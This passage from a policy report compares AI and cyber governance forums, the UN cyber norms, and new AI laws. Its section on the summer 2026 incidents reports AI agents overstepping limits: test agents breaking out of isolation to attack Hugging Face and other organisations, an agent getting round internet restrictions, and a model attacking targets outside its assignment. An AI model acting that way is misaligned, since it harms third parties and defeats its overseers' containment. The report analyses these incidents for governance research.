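| RAISE | Individual specialists | Nothing to decide | None made | None | Specialists from several | Shared understanding; weak |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and others | Co-Chairs write a summary | None made | None | United States below ministerial level | Shared understanding; weak |
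| AI summits (governments) | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Each government for itself | Low, apart from a few concrete tasks | Little | All signed in 2026 | Adopted policy; fairly strong for the institutes' network and the scientific report |
| Seoul company commitments | AI companies and two host governments | Each company for itself | High on publishing, low on stopping | Private reviewers read published documents | Main American developers signed; DeepSeek did not | Adopted policy; fairly strong |
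| White House and Munich pledges | Mostly American companies | Each company for itself | Mixed | Private reviewers rely on companies' own accounts | Main American developers signed | Adopted policy; weak |
| Official US–China talks | Officials | Both governments | Low | None | Both | Agreed text; strong |
| Scientists' dialogues | Chinese and Western researchers | The participants | Fairly high, but they bind nobody | None | Scientists only | Agreed text among scientists; strong |
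| UN talks on cyberspace | States; others are consulted | States, by consensus | Low to moderate | None; states report on themselves | All present | Adopted policy; moderate |

### What so few cases can show

The number of participants explains little about how far a forum gets. Thousands of people came to the UN Dialogue, while UNIDIR names only 26 members of RAISE, yet neither forum has got beyond a weak form of shared understanding. The forums that went further had usually given someone a task. Companies at Seoul had to publish a document by a set date, and the team commissioned at Bletchley Park to write a scientific report had to finish it before the next summit. REAIM's open invitations don't assign a task to any particular participant.

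Decision rules matter less than one might expect. The need for consensus has delayed the Geneva talks for years, but states also adopted norms for cyberspace by consensus. At the REAIM summits, each state decides for itself whether to endorse the outcome, but support still fell.

The leading powers are most willing to take part in forums that require little of them. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration and attended the UN Dialogue, but it rejected REAIM's most detailed text. The change of government in Washington could by itself explain that refusal, so it does not show that demanding texts drive powerful states away.

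None of the intergovernmental forums sends inspectors, so we cannot tell from these cases whether inspections would help. The nearest example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which both sides could monitor by satellite.

Eleven cases are too few to separate the possible explanations, and they are not independent of each other. The same governments attend most of them, and some of the same people run them. They are also prominent forums that lasted long enough to be written about. The two cases with the best evidence, the early AI summits and the Seoul commitments, date from 2023 and 2024, when the British and American governments both wanted companies to test for severe risks. Their results may be due to good design or just to favourable timing.

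Most AI forums are also less than four years old, while the cyber talks have had 28 years, so supporters of the AI forums can fairly ask for more patience.

### The UN talks on cyberspace

Russia first brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 1998. From 2004, small groups of experts nominated by governments studied it behind closed doors and published a report only if every member agreed, as Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, explains. In 2010 the experts noted that states lacked a shared understanding of the norms. By 2013 they agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. The report of 2015 recommended 11 voluntary norms, and Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, considers the negotiations behind it the most influential of all. In short, the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) recommended that states:

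1. Cooperate to make information technology more stable and secure.
2. Consider all relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of establishing who caused it.
3. Not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts.
4. Share information and help each other against terrorists and criminals.
5. Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression.
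6. Not damage or impair critical infrastructure, such as power grids, in breach of international law.
7. Protect their own critical infrastructure.
8. Respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.
9. Keep supply chains secure and curb the spread of malicious tools.
10. Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities, and share the remedies.
11. Not attack another state's emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

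The General Assembly welcomed the report without a vote on 23 December 2015. The same day, hackers cut off power to roughly 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia, which denies such accusations, had a member in the group that wrote the norms.

The sixth norm also has gaps. It covers only activity that breaches a state's obligations under international law, and each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. A government that hides dormant malware in a foreign power grid can argue that it has not damaged or impaired anything yet. Meyer treats this apparently widespread practice as evidence that states often ignore the norms.

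Open-ended working groups, which any member state could join, began meeting in 2019 alongside the last expert group and then replaced it. The second working group, from 2021 to 2025, spent much of its time debating whether the existing norms were enough. Most states that spoke thought they were and wanted to concentrate on carrying them out. Others, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, wanted new or binding rules. Kastelic found no state on record as opposing the 11 norms, which is good evidence that states share a vocabulary but doesn't show that they interpret the norms the same way.

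The working group also produced a directory that governments can use in a crisis, listing diplomats and technical experts to contact about an incident. It opened in May 2024, and UN staff test every six months whether the contacts respond.

### What states did with the norms

Kastelic names Brazil, Costa Rica, Kenya and Sri Lanka among the governments that described how they had built the norms into their domestic rules. The *Norms Implementation Checklist* (2025) from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) turns the norms into practical steps, though countries can choose which ones to follow.

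Most of this evidence comes from the governments themselves. UNIDIR's *National Survey of Implementation of United Nations Recommendations* (2022) asks each state to list its own measures. Russia submitted a review of how well its legislation complies with the norms. Such documents do not show what a country's military hackers do.

It is also hard to know what the norms caused. *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak and Rupp, 2026) examines the European Union's practice norm by norm and argues that agreement alone does not improve international security. But the European Commission proposed its first general cybersecurity directive in 2013, two years before the norms. Much of what now counts as European implementation would probably exist without the norms.

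Attacks have continued to increase. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states describe the rise in malicious incidents as "a very disturbing trend". The increase does not prove that the norms failed, because hospitals and power companies have far more connected equipment to attack than in 2015. But to show that the norms restrained states, one would need evidence of an operation that a government called off, and there is little in the public record.

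*Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, a commentary on the technology site CircleID, argues that states have not meaningfully changed their behaviour in three decades. Its main example is the fraud compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. The compounds' locations are known, and some local authorities allegedly protect them. It is unclear whether the third norm covers this fraud, because the norm concerns internationally wrongful acts, which states commit, and the fraud is committed by criminals. That this is still unclear after eleven years supports the complaint that states have not worked out what their own norms require.

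An agreement outside the UN may have had more effect for a time. In September 2015, while the United States was considering sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security firm FireEye later found fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The threat of sanctions, a reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces and the agreement could each explain part of the decline.

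### A permanent forum that keeps experts out

The second working group's final report created a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in resolution 80/16. The Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Its chair, Egriselda López, also co-chaired the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* observes that delegates to a permanent forum no longer have to spend time arguing about what will replace the current group, but they have also lost the expiring mandate that forced them to agree. The next scheduled review is a conference in about five years, and until then any state can block a decision.

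Companies and civil society groups have fared worse in the UN cyber talks than in most of the AI forums. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to attend in 2026, and that Russia alone objected to 43. The applicants included security companies and people who respond to attacks. Any state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Hakmeh and Kaspar have an interest in the matter because states had blocked both of their organisations, but EU Cyber Direct gives the same totals.

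Russia argues that participants should be objective and that some of these groups had made politicised assessments, according to *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Kommersant also reports that European countries had turned down some Russian organisations. Both sides have therefore used the rule, though apparently not on the same scale.

Canada and Chile, with the support of 42 states, had proposed a remedy that would have required an objecting state to publish its reasons and allowed a majority vote to settle the matter. Meyer reports that the proposal failed because states that did not want outsiders to have more influence opposed it. Excluded experts may still be able to brief two informal working groups, which UNODA scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, but delegations disagree about how freely those groups can invite people.

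The cyber talks give supporters of AI dialogue a reason for patience. Rival governments agreed on norms, kept them through a war in Europe and set up a working list of contacts. Critics have at least as much reason for doubt, because 28 years of talks have not produced an outside check on any state.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading AI developers changed their conduct for several weeks in response to a series of break-ins by their own software.

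Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which investigated separately, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

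The pauses followed in August. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "critical" level for hacking, and that the company had stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a halt to external hacking tests and a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments.

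OpenAI paused training again in September, this time more broadly, and said it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, said the trigger was an agent that got round internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI paused because it had failed to contain its own agents.

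The pauses are the clearest example of changed conduct in the AI cases, although most of the evidence about them comes from the companies. They were also brief. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large training run.

These pauses do not seem to have required earlier dialogue. In February Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause, and it paused in August anyway. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers has to worry about lawsuits, investigators and customers, regardless of what it signed in Seoul. Under the Seoul text, companies are also meant to stop before a risk becomes intolerable, but these companies stopped after the harm had occurred.

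Dialogue may still have helped with the concepts, since OpenAI judged Astra by the risk levels in its own framework, which the Bletchley summit may have hastened. The summits' contribution to testing is a little easier to trace. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government had launched at Bletchley Park, tested Astra before its release with the safeguards against hacking switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The public learned this on 28 September, after the release had begun, so the published result cannot have prompted the August pauses.

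The UN cyber talks had little to offer. The July session opened on the day OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of that session, records many warnings that AI makes attacks faster and easier, but also requests not to duplicate the UN's work on AI governance. The 11 norms concern what states do or knowingly allow, so they do not cover an attack that a government neither carried out nor knew about. The eighth norm comes closest, because a country whose power company was attacked by an American AI agent could use it to ask Washington for help stopping the attack. The UN directory should list someone to call.

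That official might know nothing about the agent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information from 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Some governments may have arrangements they do not publish.

### When promises became law

A company can end a pause whenever it likes. Since 2025, legislators in Europe and the United States have turned several voluntary practices into legal requirements, which are harder for companies to abandon.

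Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act provides for fines from August 2026. A code of practice sets out how companies can comply, and it calls for a safety framework similar to the one in the Seoul commitments. Mistral signed the code after failing to publish the framework it had promised at Seoul.

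Velasco and colleagues, who wrote before the code was finished, credit the summits with giving it a platform to build on. The chronology partly supports this claim. The European Parliament had already called for duties on the makers of such models in June 2023, before either the White House commitments or Bletchley Park, so the EU would almost certainly have passed some law without the summits. The details might have been different, because in 2023 hardly anyone was writing safety frameworks that officials could copy.

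California provides a more direct link between voluntary practice and law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The legislature noted in the Act's findings that leading developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was uneven. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

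It is unclear how much of this the Seoul summit caused. The first company frameworks predated the summit, as did a stricter bill that a Californian senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor later vetoed. By the time legislators tried again, about a dozen companies had published frameworks, many of them by the Seoul deadline, so it was harder to argue that the requirement was impractical. The summit probably made the law easier to pass and shaped it a little, but the demand for a law came from elsewhere.

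Laws also have weaknesses. A Californian developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, much as the Seoul text allowed. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for such companies. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, though it did not postpone those on general-purpose models. But a Californian prosecutor can now take a developer to court for ignoring its own framework, which no forum could do.

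### Conditions for getting beyond a text

Four conditions recur in the cases where a forum led to more than a document. They come from the same cases they are meant to explain, so they are hypotheses to test on later forums. Each has at least one exception.

Forums did better when specific people had to produce a specific thing by a set date. The company frameworks and the scientific report both fit this pattern, and EU Cyber Direct attributes the cyber group's results to the approaching end of its mandate. The work on risk thresholds fits least well, because ministers at Seoul set themselves a deadline and missed it.

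It also helped if a domestic organisation had the staff and money to continue the work after the delegates left. Britain's institute was still testing models in 2026, long after the summits had turned to investment. America's institute fits this pattern poorly, because it kept testing but its cooperation with other countries became less certain.

Participants acted more readily when the action required little of them or already suited them. Companies described their models' abilities, for example, and the two presidents agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. These situations are closer to Game A. The main exception among governments is the A Coruña text, which lost support even though it required almost nothing.

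Finally, it mattered who asked participants afterwards what they had done. The companies that signed the Munich accord answered a senator's questions more readily than they updated the accord's website. Developers in California are now accountable to the state. The Seoul frameworks fit this condition least well, because most signatories published one even though no government could punish them for not doing so.
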